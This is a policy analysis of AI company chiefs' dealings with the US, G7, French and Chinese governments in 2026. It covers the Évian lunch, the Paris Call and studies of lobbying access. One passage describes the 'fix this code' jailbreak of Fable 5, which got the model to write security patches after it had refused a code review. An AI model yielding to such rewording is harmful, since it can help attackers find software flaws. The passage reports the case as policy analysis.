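The task force seems to have recognized the difficulty. By mid-November it was urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website. If agencies follow that advice, companies will have gained a practical benefit, though it would not necessarily protect them from private lawsuits, such as the class action OpenAI faces over the Hugging Face break-in.

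Officials at CAISSI, the government's renamed testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A chief who can reach the White House may therefore also reach the people who supervise the tests of his company's models.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work if the government and others take part. So far the government has contributed mostly warnings. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

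### Which gains lasted?

Huang's deal had the clearest terms, and he knew what he was giving up when he agreed to it. OpenAI's dealings with the government were less predictable. The 30-day limit that the industry had won stayed in the executive order, but within weeks the government handled a new model differently. OpenAI gave up control over who could use GPT-5.6 first, a concession it had not offered and did not want to make permanent.

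At the end of November, AI companies still faced no new legislation, which benefited Meta and Nvidia as much as the companies whose chiefs had asked for stricter rules. It is doubtful that the lunch contributed much to this, because Trump had rejected a slowdown before the guests arrived. The accord mainly gave him a document to cite when critics asked what he was doing about safety.

Amodei gained the least on substance. He had asked for a slower pace across the industry, but the page he signed does not mention a slowdown, and the Pentagon's designation stayed in force. He did regain direct access to the president, which Anthropic had lacked when it most needed it, in February and June.

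## How do AI company chiefs deal with foreign governments?

AI company chiefs mostly meet foreign officials who want their models and fear losing access to them. The chiefs cannot fully reassure these officials, because their own governments decide whether they may supply the models. On 12 June 2026, the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Five days later, company chiefs, foreign officials and US officials had lunch together in Évian-les-Bains, France.

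### The lunch at Évian

The G7 brings together the leaders of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. In 2026, when France held the presidency, President Emmanuel Macron invited about a dozen technology executives to a working lunch on the last day of the summit. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), this was the first time the heads of AI companies had joined a working session with G7 leaders.

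President Trump sat between OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Axios' *New global order* reported that Macron sat across the table, between Dario Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Howard Lutnick, who had imposed the controls, also attended, as did Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang. The other guests ran smaller companies, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Sakana AI in Japan. Every G7 country had at least one company present, which Bitter interprets as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

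Several executives also held bilateral meetings, which leaders at summits usually hold with each other. Amodei, Altman and Wang each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister normally sits. Altman met many of the other leaders too, and they repeatedly told him they wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Macron and Amodei discussed how Europeans might get access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

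Nobody seems to have confronted Trump about the suspension at the meeting. Mistral's chief, Arthur Mensch, said it "wasn't addressed head-on" and came up only through discussion of interdependent supply chains, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Trump talked about his uncle, an engineer at MIT, and the ceasefire with Iran. Afterwards he said the talks with Anthropic were "going fine".

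### What Amodei, Altman and Hassabis proposed

Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". He wanted democracies to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, where the supplier controls who may use a model and on what conditions. Anthropic already did this with Mythos. He also proposed a trade in chips and components that excludes China, and joint work on the dangers of AI in hacking, bioterrorism and intelligence. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes these details to anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC.

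The same sources said Amodei wanted the United States to lead this coalition, even though its government had just shut down Anthropic's products. An agreement on access among allies could have reopened the foreign market that Anthropic had lost.

Altman called for an international forum that would set standards for testing models, publish impartial analysis of their abilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

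The three proposals overlap a good deal. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the United States would lead the work on standards, and that standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead.

Mensch was wary, telling POLITICO that owning and enforcing the standards is a good way for a company to become "unassailable" outside its home country. His company, Mistral, competes with the American laboratories and would like to avoid their rules, but he is right that whoever writes a test strongly influences which models pass it.

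Tom Wheeler, in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), advised the leaders to accept the idea. But he wanted governments and civil society to help write the standards, and he wanted the standards to be enforceable. He cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore those standards risk being blacklisted, which damages their banks. Lehane's "pathway" also implies a penalty, since a country that stayed outside the standards might lose access to the models, but this would punish governments rather than companies that break the rules.

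### What the leaders did with the proposals

In their joint statement, the G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They also agreed in general terms to share data and develop common methods for evaluating models, but they created neither a forum nor a standards body. The G7 already had a voluntary code of conduct and reporting scheme for AI developers, the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the leaders' texts did not mention it.

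Macron promised a platform for democracies to define standards, and the G7 planned a ministerial meeting for September to work on it. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

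The G7's digital ministers, including the United States, met online on 20 October. The meeting produced only a statement by its French chair, which mentions a dedicated high-level group as one option for better coordination, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合* (春夏冬, 2026). Four G7 groups already handle parts of the subject, and the ministers preferred to build on such existing work. Four months after the lunch, the possible high-level group was the closest thing the G7 had to Altman's forum or Hassabis's standards body.

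Amodei's idea about chips was closer to what Washington was already doing. The State Department had launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in December 2025. That was six months before the lunch, so Amodei cannot take credit for the initiative. Ten more partners, including Germany and the European Union, joined at a summit on 25 and 26 June.

### What a company can offer, and what it cannot promise

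A frontier company has several things a foreign government wants. Early access to a model like Mythos would help the country's security specialists defend its systems. A company can also tell a foreign testing institute what its models can do and how they fail.

Governments want data centres for the investment, and because computers on national soil seem safer than computers abroad. The projects also bring jobs, though mostly during construction. According to *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026), Macron went into the summit with a plan by the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend up to €75 billion on data centres in France.

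No American company can promise that supply will continue. Altman told the leaders at the lunch that OpenAI is an American company and "will be governed by the laws of the United States". The allies knew that the decision lay with the US government. Their representatives discussed the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme mainly with Lutnick, at the summit's opening dinner, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The scheme would give chosen countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models.

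European leaders tried to persuade Washington that access was in its interest. According to The National (2026), European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that the European and American economies already relied on each other's technology and that their financial systems were connected.

Macron was blunter, calling the American response "strictly nationalist", though he thought it a "good thing" that American officials now recognized the dangers of frontier models. He warned that American AI firms could lose value if their government switched off foreigners' access, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed, according to Newsday (2026). The warning gave Trump a commercial reason to relent, since customers who expect to lose a product will pay less for it or look for another supplier.

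Macron expected progress on access within weeks. Foreign users did regain access to Fable 5, but through Anthropic's own settlement with the US government, and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations. In mid-July, Bitter still described the trusted partners programme as a "reported initiative".

The smaller companies at Évian saw an opportunity in this. Carney had said on his way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, was offering governments ownership of their models, data and computing power, according to Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*. If a government runs a model on its own machines, Washington cannot shut it off by sending the developer a letter. But the model is less capable, and the government would probably still need American chips to run it.

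### Agreements with Britain and the United Arab Emirates

Altman signed a memorandum of understanding with Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, in July 2025. The two sides agreed to look for uses of OpenAI's models in public services and to explore investment in British data centres. OpenAI also agreed to share technical information with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic had signed a similar memorandum that February.

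Neither memorandum is legally binding, so the government doesn't have to buy anything and the company doesn't have to build anything. They are useful because they give officials and engineers permission to work together. Even that work depends on the US government. Without an exemption, Lutnick's June letter would have shut out British government testers as well.

In May 2025, OpenAI launched a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It helps partner countries build data centres and adapt its models to local needs, and in return they invest in American infrastructure. The first project was Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

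Contracts between companies are enforceable, unlike the British memoranda. But the data centre needs Nvidia's chips, which require US export licences, and OpenAI negotiated the project in coordination with the US government. The Emirates therefore needed an understanding with Washington as well as a deal with Altman.

A company can also change its plans. Norway was the programme's first European partner. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) links to a later report that Microsoft took over the Norwegian data centre as OpenAI stalled its investments.

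### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part.

Canada and the Netherlands published different lists of signatories to the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Sakana AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the additions but not the omission.

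Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany and Italy are missing from both lists. Google's absence is notable because Hassabis had asked for international standards at Évian.

The signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Evaluation:** They will develop a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
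- **Responsibility:** Developers will disclose what their models can do and their known risks. They will also build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Warnings:** Governments and companies will share timely information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The shutdown commitment is the most specific, and it covers models the public never sees. Much of the rest gives the companies wide discretion. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could argue that it already does enough. The signatories also agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting incidents across borders.

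The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. The text supports the complaint, since it sets no deadlines for its commitments and no common limit on risk, such as an AI ability that would oblige every developer to stop. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities set or recognize, so a company in a country without such standards has none to follow.

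Signing required little of Amodei and Altman, because both had publicly asked for stronger rules than these and their companies had already made similar promises at the White House in September. Macron got the signatures of two leading American developers without the signature of the US government. Their signatures are useful to him only as long as that government lets the developers keep their promises to share information.

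### How China handles its executives

Chinese AI executives have less freedom to deal with foreign governments on their own. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans before leaving and brief officials when they returned. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain one of them to gain leverage over China. In 2018 Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States.

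According to the same report, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, turned down an invitation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He had met Premier Li Qiang in January, and in February he attended a meeting where President Xi Jinping addressed the heads of China's largest private companies. So Liang also had access to the top of his government, but he did not use it to negotiate publicly with other governments.

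Beijing has also used travel limits to influence a business deal. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had barred two founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, from leaving China while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

The Chinese state prefers to conduct international AI diplomacy itself. Five national ministries and agencies and the city of Shanghai organized the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that Premier Li had proposed the organization a year earlier.

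These controls are not total. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. American chiefs face limits too, since US export rules can restrict the technical information they give to foreigners. But Amodei didn't need Washington's approval to meet Macron, and they met while the two governments disagreed about his company's products.

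An American chief who wants to sell in China may need the support of both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met China's commerce minister in Beijing in July 2025, days after he had persuaded Washington to let Nvidia resume sales of a chip designed for the Chinese market. Two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials went on to discourage Chinese companies from buying it.

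### Are these companies like states?

Axios wrote after the Évian lunch that AI companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". Wheeler described the guests as "sovereigns of intelligence" sitting beside "sovereigns of geography".

Some of these companies' work resembles that of a foreign ministry. They employ former diplomats, hold bilateral meetings and sign declarations alongside governments. Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy and Anthropic's Jack Clark sit with several heads of state on an AI commission that a UN agency helped launch in July. Some of the companies' choices about foreign customers also look like sanctions. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, though no law required it to.

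AI company chiefs deal with foreign governments without the protections that states and their officials have. A company has no territory of its own, so its offices, data centres and staff are always under some government's law. Unlike a foreign minister on an official visit, a chief executive is not immune from arrest. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, although he was a French citizen and had met President Macron.

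Companies cannot make treaties. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that Iran's oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, not a treaty as Britain had argued. A company may still be able to take a government to arbitration over such a contract, but not over a non-binding memorandum.

The Évian seating plan is weak evidence of equality, since a host can seat anyone next to a president. The Policy Center for the New South sees the summit as institutions adapting to new circumstances, not as a fundamental break with precedent. Events the week before support this more modest reading. Lutnick's letter had taken Anthropic's best models off the world market, and Amodei could not restore them for foreign leaders who wanted them back.

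## Does personal access change what governments decide?

Jensen Huang lobbied Washington in person and Nvidia got its export licences, but the lobbying may not have been the reason. A company as important as Nvidia would probably get both a hearing and some favourable decisions, because officials care about its jobs, taxes and technology. Comparisons of companies with and without access therefore tend to overstate the effect of access.

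The comparison can also mislead in the other direction and make access look harmful, because companies often ask for meetings when they are in trouble. Dario Amodei spoke to cabinet secretaries on 12 June 2026 because officials wanted his product withdrawn, and it was offline by that night.

Researchers also miss most of the contacts. In April 2017 President Trump closed the White House visitor logs to the public, which made a thorough study of visits to his administration impossible, according to Financial Advisor's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price*. Visitor logs don't record phone calls like Andy Jassy's. Failed approaches are even harder to find, since a chief who is refused a favour has little reason to announce it.

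### What investors think a meeting is worth

Before the logs closed, the finance scholars Brown and Huang used them in their paper *All the President's Friends* to identify 2,401 White House meetings between federal officials and executives of listed American companies from 2009 to 2015. In a typical year, only about 11% of the companies in their sample had an executive who visited, but those companies made up about 40% of the sample's market value.

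They measured the "abnormal return" on each company's shares, the part of the gain or loss that a standard model of share prices does not predict. The abnormal return averaged 0.38%, or $38 million for a company worth $10 billion, from one day before a meeting to ten days after it. The figure was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Barack Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27% for the rest.

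The timing of a visit proves little, because an executive may have visited just as good news was coming anyway. The 2016 election offers a better test, because Trump's victory cut off access for companies that had it under Obama, for reasons unrelated to any one company. Over the next three days, their shares did about 0.70% worse than those of similar companies. Brown and Huang allowed for differences in donations, lobbying and government contracts, but investors may also have expected Trump's policies to hurt companies that had done well under Obama.

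Share prices show only what investors expect, so Brown and Huang also compared visitors with similar companies that had not visited. They found that the visitors went on to win more government contracts and more favourable regulatory decisions. This is closer to evidence that access changes decisions, although the researchers could not tell whether a contract was already likely when the executive arrived.

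*Who Pays a Visit to Brussels?* (Biguri and Stahl, 2024) covers 1,410 meetings between listed companies and members of the European Commission from 2014 to 2019. American companies' shares gained almost 0.7% around a meeting, while European companies' shares gained about 0.2%, which could be due to chance. American companies that had met a Commissioner were around 30% more likely to get a merger approved without conditions than similar American companies that had not. European companies saw no such benefit, perhaps because they had less to fear from the Commission. Biguri and Stahl could not tell which companies had asked for a meeting and been refused.

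The data include several companies that now build frontier models. Google had the most meetings of any company, with 55, and Facebook and Microsoft had 30 each. During the same five years, the European Commission fined Google more than €8 billion in three competition cases. Access did not protect Google from enforcement, though the fines might have been higher without the meetings.

Researchers cannot use share prices to measure Anthropic's access in June 2026, because its shares were not yet publicly traded. Only a handful of frontier companies exist, and the decisions about them differ so much that averages would mean little.

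### What clients pay lobbyists for

Companies would probably not pay much for access if it were worthless. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) tested whether lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress were paid for their access. When a senator left office, former aides who had become lobbyists lost a contact in power but knew as much about legislation as before. Their revenue fell by 24%.

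An earlier version of the paper by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimates that a lobbyist with a typical practice lost about $182,000 a year in revenue when the connection ended. Revenue was still about 20% lower three years later. Lobbyists connected to senators on the Finance Committee lost 36%, while those whose former employers sat on neither of the two main money committees had no measurable loss. The researchers found that clients paid less once the connection had gone, but had no direct evidence that clients had been getting what they wanted from Congress.

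The finding suggests that access depends on a relationship with a particular official and can disappear when that official leaves. Anthropic hired several officials from the outgoing Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI testing institute. Kahn reports that these hires antagonized Trump's team. After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic engaged Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm known for its connections to Trump's circle. Many others were hiring such firms too. According to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate America Retools Lobbying Strategies in Trump 2.0* (2026), revenue had soared at lobbying firms close to the president, who was making more of the executive branch's decisions himself.

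Clients also pay more for expertise, but the premium is smaller than for connections. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi analysed American lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign, and as an expert if the lobbyist worked on a narrow range of issues. Clients paid 8% to 10% more for work by a team with a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more for work by a team with a relevant expert.

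Politicians seem to value lobbyists' expertise for its own sake. About 26% of the specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the generalists. A politician who wanted only donations or favours would have no obvious reason to look across party lines for specialists in particular.

Expertise may matter more in frontier AI than in the industries Bertrand and colleagues studied. A bank regulator can hire another specialist in banking law, but few people outside Anthropic could explain how Fable 5's safeguards worked. A company chief who understands the technology has both a connection and expertise, so it is difficult to tell which one persuades an official.

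### What officials do with a request

The best evidence on how people get access comes from an experiment described in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who would attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only 64 randomly chosen offices that the visitors were "local campaign donors". It told the other 127 that they were "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same.

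When the email mentioned donors, 12.5% of offices (eight of 64) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% (three of 127) when it did not. These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Kalla and Broockman calculate that chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred times. Mentioning donors made much less difference to whether a group got any meeting: 48% did when the email mentioned them and 43% did when it did not.

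Because CREDO chose the offices at random, the difference in seniority must come from the wording or from chance. We can learn little from the experiment about what the meetings achieved, because only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

In 2018 the first Trump administration began taxing Chinese imports and let companies apply for exemptions. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the outcomes of 7,015 applications with the companies' political donations in the 2016 election, made well before anyone knew about the tariffs. Officials approved 1,022 of the applications, or 14.6%.

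A company that had given considerably more than average to Republicans (one standard deviation more) was 3.9 percentage points more likely to win an exemption. The same increase in donations to Democrats made it 3.4 points less likely. Higher spending on lobbying added 2.2 points. Applications that met the official criteria also did better. The researchers estimate that if political connections had played no part, officials would have approved about 928 applications instead of 1,022. That difference of about 94 is a net figure, because some companies lost an exemption over their politics.

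Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials were trading favours and punishing opponents, because donations to the opposing party hurt an applicant's chances of an exemption. Those donations should not have hurt if lobbying only gave officials useful information. The researchers found no such pattern in a separate exemption programme for steel and aluminium, which the Commerce Department ran with oversight from an inspector general. The two programmes covered different goods, so oversight may not be the only reason for the difference.

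This study is the most relevant to AI policy under Trump, although it measures money and lobbying instead of meetings. The June 2026 directive also came from a process that other departments did not formally review. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was by then the largest donor to Trump's main political fund, MAGA Inc., while Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei had donated to Kamala Harris. Kahn thinks Dario Amodei was probably right to blame politics for much of the hostility towards Anthropic. The tariff results make that explanation more plausible, but they cannot show that donations affected any decision about Anthropic or OpenAI.

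### Why did the June controls end?

On Monday 15 June, Anthropic's specialists met government officials in Washington but did not get the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted. By 30 June the controls were gone. Tom Brown may have helped by taking over much of the negotiating from Amodei, whose manner officials had complained about. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages", and suggested that a change of attitude might be enough if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak.

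But several other things changed during the dispute, and none of them explains the whole outcome.

| What changed | When | Why it is not a full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The negotiators | Brown and Sarah Heck were on the calls by 13 June | The controls lasted another 17 days |
| The safeguards | Anthropic trained a new classifier during the second half of June | It explains the return of Fable 5 better than that of Mythos 5, which came back first and with fewer safeguards |
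| The test results | CAISI and the NSA rejected the first fixes and later accepted others | The agencies have not published what they tested or when they were satisfied |
| Anthropic's commitments | Anthropic announced them on 30 June | Some of them described work it was already doing |
| Outside pressure | Security experts wrote on 14 June, European leaders complained that week, and a customer sued on 23 June | The government kept the controls for more than two weeks after the experts' letter |

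Congress probably mattered less, because the House hearing at which members challenged the export bureau's chief took place in July, after the controls had ended. Officials may have wanted to settle before such questions came, but that is hard to show.

The government's own preparations could also have played a part. One official said in June that Fable 5 should stay offline until the government had strengthened its defences. Trump's executive order gave agencies until 2 July to do that, and the controls ended two days before that deadline. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with Anthropic mostly having to wait.

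On 12 June Amodei had access to cabinet secretaries but would not withdraw the model, and he lost. Later in the month Brown had access and Anthropic changed its safeguards, and the government relented. This suggests that access without concessions was not enough. The main difficulty is that Anthropic never tried concessions without personal access, so we don't know whether it could have got the same result by sending the new classifier to CAISI and waiting.

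Brown may also have made the technical work succeed by learning what worried government specialists and telling Anthropic's engineers what to fix. In that case, both Brown and the classifier would help explain the outcome. The government might have accepted the classifier on its merits, but Anthropic might have taken longer to build the right one without Brown.

A dated record of the agencies' test results would help most. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls within hours of the last agency's approval, the tests probably decided the matter; if he had the approvals for a week and acted only when Brown called, access probably did. Drafts of Lutnick's letters would show whether Anthropic's negotiators changed the terms, and a written list of the conditions officials had in mind on 12 June would show whether they later relaxed them. A case in which another company faced a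 similar jailbreak and had a similar fix, but no senior executive called officials, would also help.

OpenAI's experience is the closest available comparison. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced the limits on GPT-5.6. Both companies could then offer their most sensitive models only to partners that officials had approved. Their relations with the White House were very different, so the similar outcome suggests that officials were applying a broader policy to powerful models, whoever was negotiating. But the two cases are not independent, since OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

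### Whether the government intervenes

Access could affect whether a government intervenes. In the strongest example from AI, access worked against the company concerned. Jassy reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first, and Amodei then had to change the minds of people who had already heard that his product was dangerous.

Jassy was also an unusually credible messenger. Bertrand and colleagues explain that, in theories of lobbying, officials should give more weight to a message that hurts the sender. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so a warning from Jassy seemed to go against Amazon's interest. Amazon also had reasons to want safe models on its cloud service and good relations with the government, but Bessent could not have dismissed Jassy as just another rival.

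The same theories suggest that an official learns most by hearing from two people with opposite interests, because each can expose the other's exaggerations. Bessent heard from both Jassy and Amodei, but a day apart, and the short deadline left little time to test what Amodei told him.

The government might have acted even without Jassy's call, since the NSA had reportedly wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The call may therefore have affected when the government acted more than whether it did.

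Anthropic's own access did not prevent the intervention. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order, dealing with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and security agencies. These contacts may even have made officials angrier, because those who had vouched for the company had more to lose when it caused trouble. One official told Axios that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance after the Pentagon dispute and now regretted it.

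Meta also failed, though its dispute was about competition law instead of AI. Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, put the Trump ally Dana White on Meta's board and promoted a prominent Republican to run its global affairs. Zuckerberg hoped, according to Kahn, that Trump would get the government to drop its antitrust case against Meta, but the case went ahead.

### Timing and form

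Delaying a decision takes less influence than reversing it. In May 2026, David Sacks persuaded Trump in a single phone call to postpone signing the executive order. Sacks was not a company chief, but the call shows how much a person with direct access to this president can do in one morning. It may also have changed some of the order's contents.

Amodei could not get a delay in his dispute with the Pentagon, despite almost three months of talks with its under secretary, Emil Michael, and a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Trump acted before Hegseth's deadline passed. Michael was still sending Amodei draft terms the following week, which suggests that even a willing negotiator at the Pentagon could not control the timetable.

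Access may also affect whether the government makes a request, as it did with OpenAI, or issues an order, as it did with Anthropic. But officials had asked Amodei first, so Altman's better relations with the White House may have mattered less than OpenAI's willingness to agree.

Altman's dealings with the Pentagon in February are clearer evidence against the idea that access changes how governments carry out their decisions. He had good access and was about to give officials the contract language they wanted, but they ignored his plea not to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He was only asking for a milder way to carry out a decision they had already made.

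### Terms and duration

Nvidia's revenue-sharing agreement is good evidence that a chief can influence terms, because export rules do not normally put a price on a licence and someone had to negotiate the figure. OpenAI also got the Pentagon to add a promise about domestic surveillance. In both cases the company had first accepted what the government wanted most, so access may have helped only with the remaining terms.

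By contrast, personal access appears to have changed little in the safety accord of 29 September. Amodei's dinner with Trump did not get a slowdown into the text, and Zuckerberg signed the same document as his competitors. When the government wants every company to sign a single document, a chief has less room to obtain special terms, however well he knows the president.

The effect of access on how long restrictions last is the hardest to judge. The export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and its executives could reach Lutnick and other senior officials throughout. But OpenAI's staff were also talking to officials every day, and the company was still holding back GPT-5.6 at the start of July, when Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide. If good relations reliably shortened restrictions, OpenAI's should have ended first, unless officials considered its new model more dangerous or had not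 finished testing it.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic has lasted since March, although Amodei met Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles in April and the president in September. Trump could have told Hegseth to withdraw the designation after either meeting, so Anthropic had access to someone with the power to help. It still would not accept the contract clause Hegseth had demanded.

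## What skills does this work take, and who in the company should do it?

Anthropic could reach senior officials for most of 2026 but spent much of the year in disputes with them. By October, people in both parties had lost patience with AI company chiefs in general. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, an Axios report, Curi (2026) found lawmakers and congressional staff who wished the chiefs would keep quiet and build safe products. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public.

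Someone who negotiates for an AI company has to explain a technical risk so that an official can act on it, be reachable and able to commit the company, and know which concessions would do the company little harm. They also have to understand the government's politics, report bad news early, and take the same position in public as in private. Each of these skills mattered in at least one dispute in 2026, usually because the company handled it badly.

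### Explaining a technical risk

*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a three-word jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. The researchers gave the model code with known flaws and asked it to review the code for security issues, but it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches, and the researchers turned its output by hand into scripts for testing them. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws.

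Amodei told officials on 12 June that the bypass was narrow. This was probably accurate, but it only compared the bypass with other bypasses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the model withdrawn that day, and before he would change his mind he needed to hear what attackers could now do that they couldn't do a week earlier. The answer was fairly reassuring, because the technique did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous ability, finding several flaws and linking them into an attack without human help.

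Amodei said that other models could do the same things, but he asked officials to take his word for it. An engineer could have typed the same three words into a rival's model while officials watched. Anthropic carefully compared its model with others only after that phone call.

### Being reachable, with the power to commit

Anthropic says it took 75 minutes to get Amodei on the phone that day. Kahn reports that anonymous officials then repeatedly portrayed him as arrogant and aloof.

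A chief can't answer every call, because he will sometimes be asleep or on a flight. A company can give a second person written authority to act, for example to take a model offline for up to three days without asking anyone. Without that authority, whoever answers the phone can only promise to find the chief, which sounds like stalling to an official with a deadline.

### Cheap concessions and red lines

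In his talks with the Pentagon, Amodei knew which two restrictions he would not drop. But Anthropic had already given up most of the others, so when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline, Amodei had little left to trade except those two.

Anthropic did better in June, when it agreed to block Amazon's technique. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, had written that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model less useful to defenders. She was partly right, since the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. But CAISI and the NSA accepted the classifier, and Anthropic could offer its product again.

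The classifier was an acceptable concession because Anthropic could adjust it later and had never promised anyone that it would not interfere with such requests. A company can offer extra testing time and computing power for the same reason. It should also ask whether it would accept the same demand from every other government, because other governments will hear about the concession.

### Politics and the choice of an outside expert

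Moussouris was an excellent choice on technical grounds. She runs Luta Security, used to work on security at Microsoft, and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. The specialists who signed the open letter of 14 June agreed with her on the main points.

The choice went badly politically. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, pointed out on X that her profile listed her pronouns and showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. He wrote that Anthropic's people "really just don't get it". Chris Krebs then vouched for her analysis. Trump had fired Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency in 2020 for contradicting his claims of election fraud.

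A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and suggested that choosing her may have contributed to the export controls. Her selection was probably not a main cause, because the NSA had reportedly wanted controls even before Fable 5 came out. More likely, Anthropic lost the benefit of her review because officials who distrusted her had an easy reason to ignore it.

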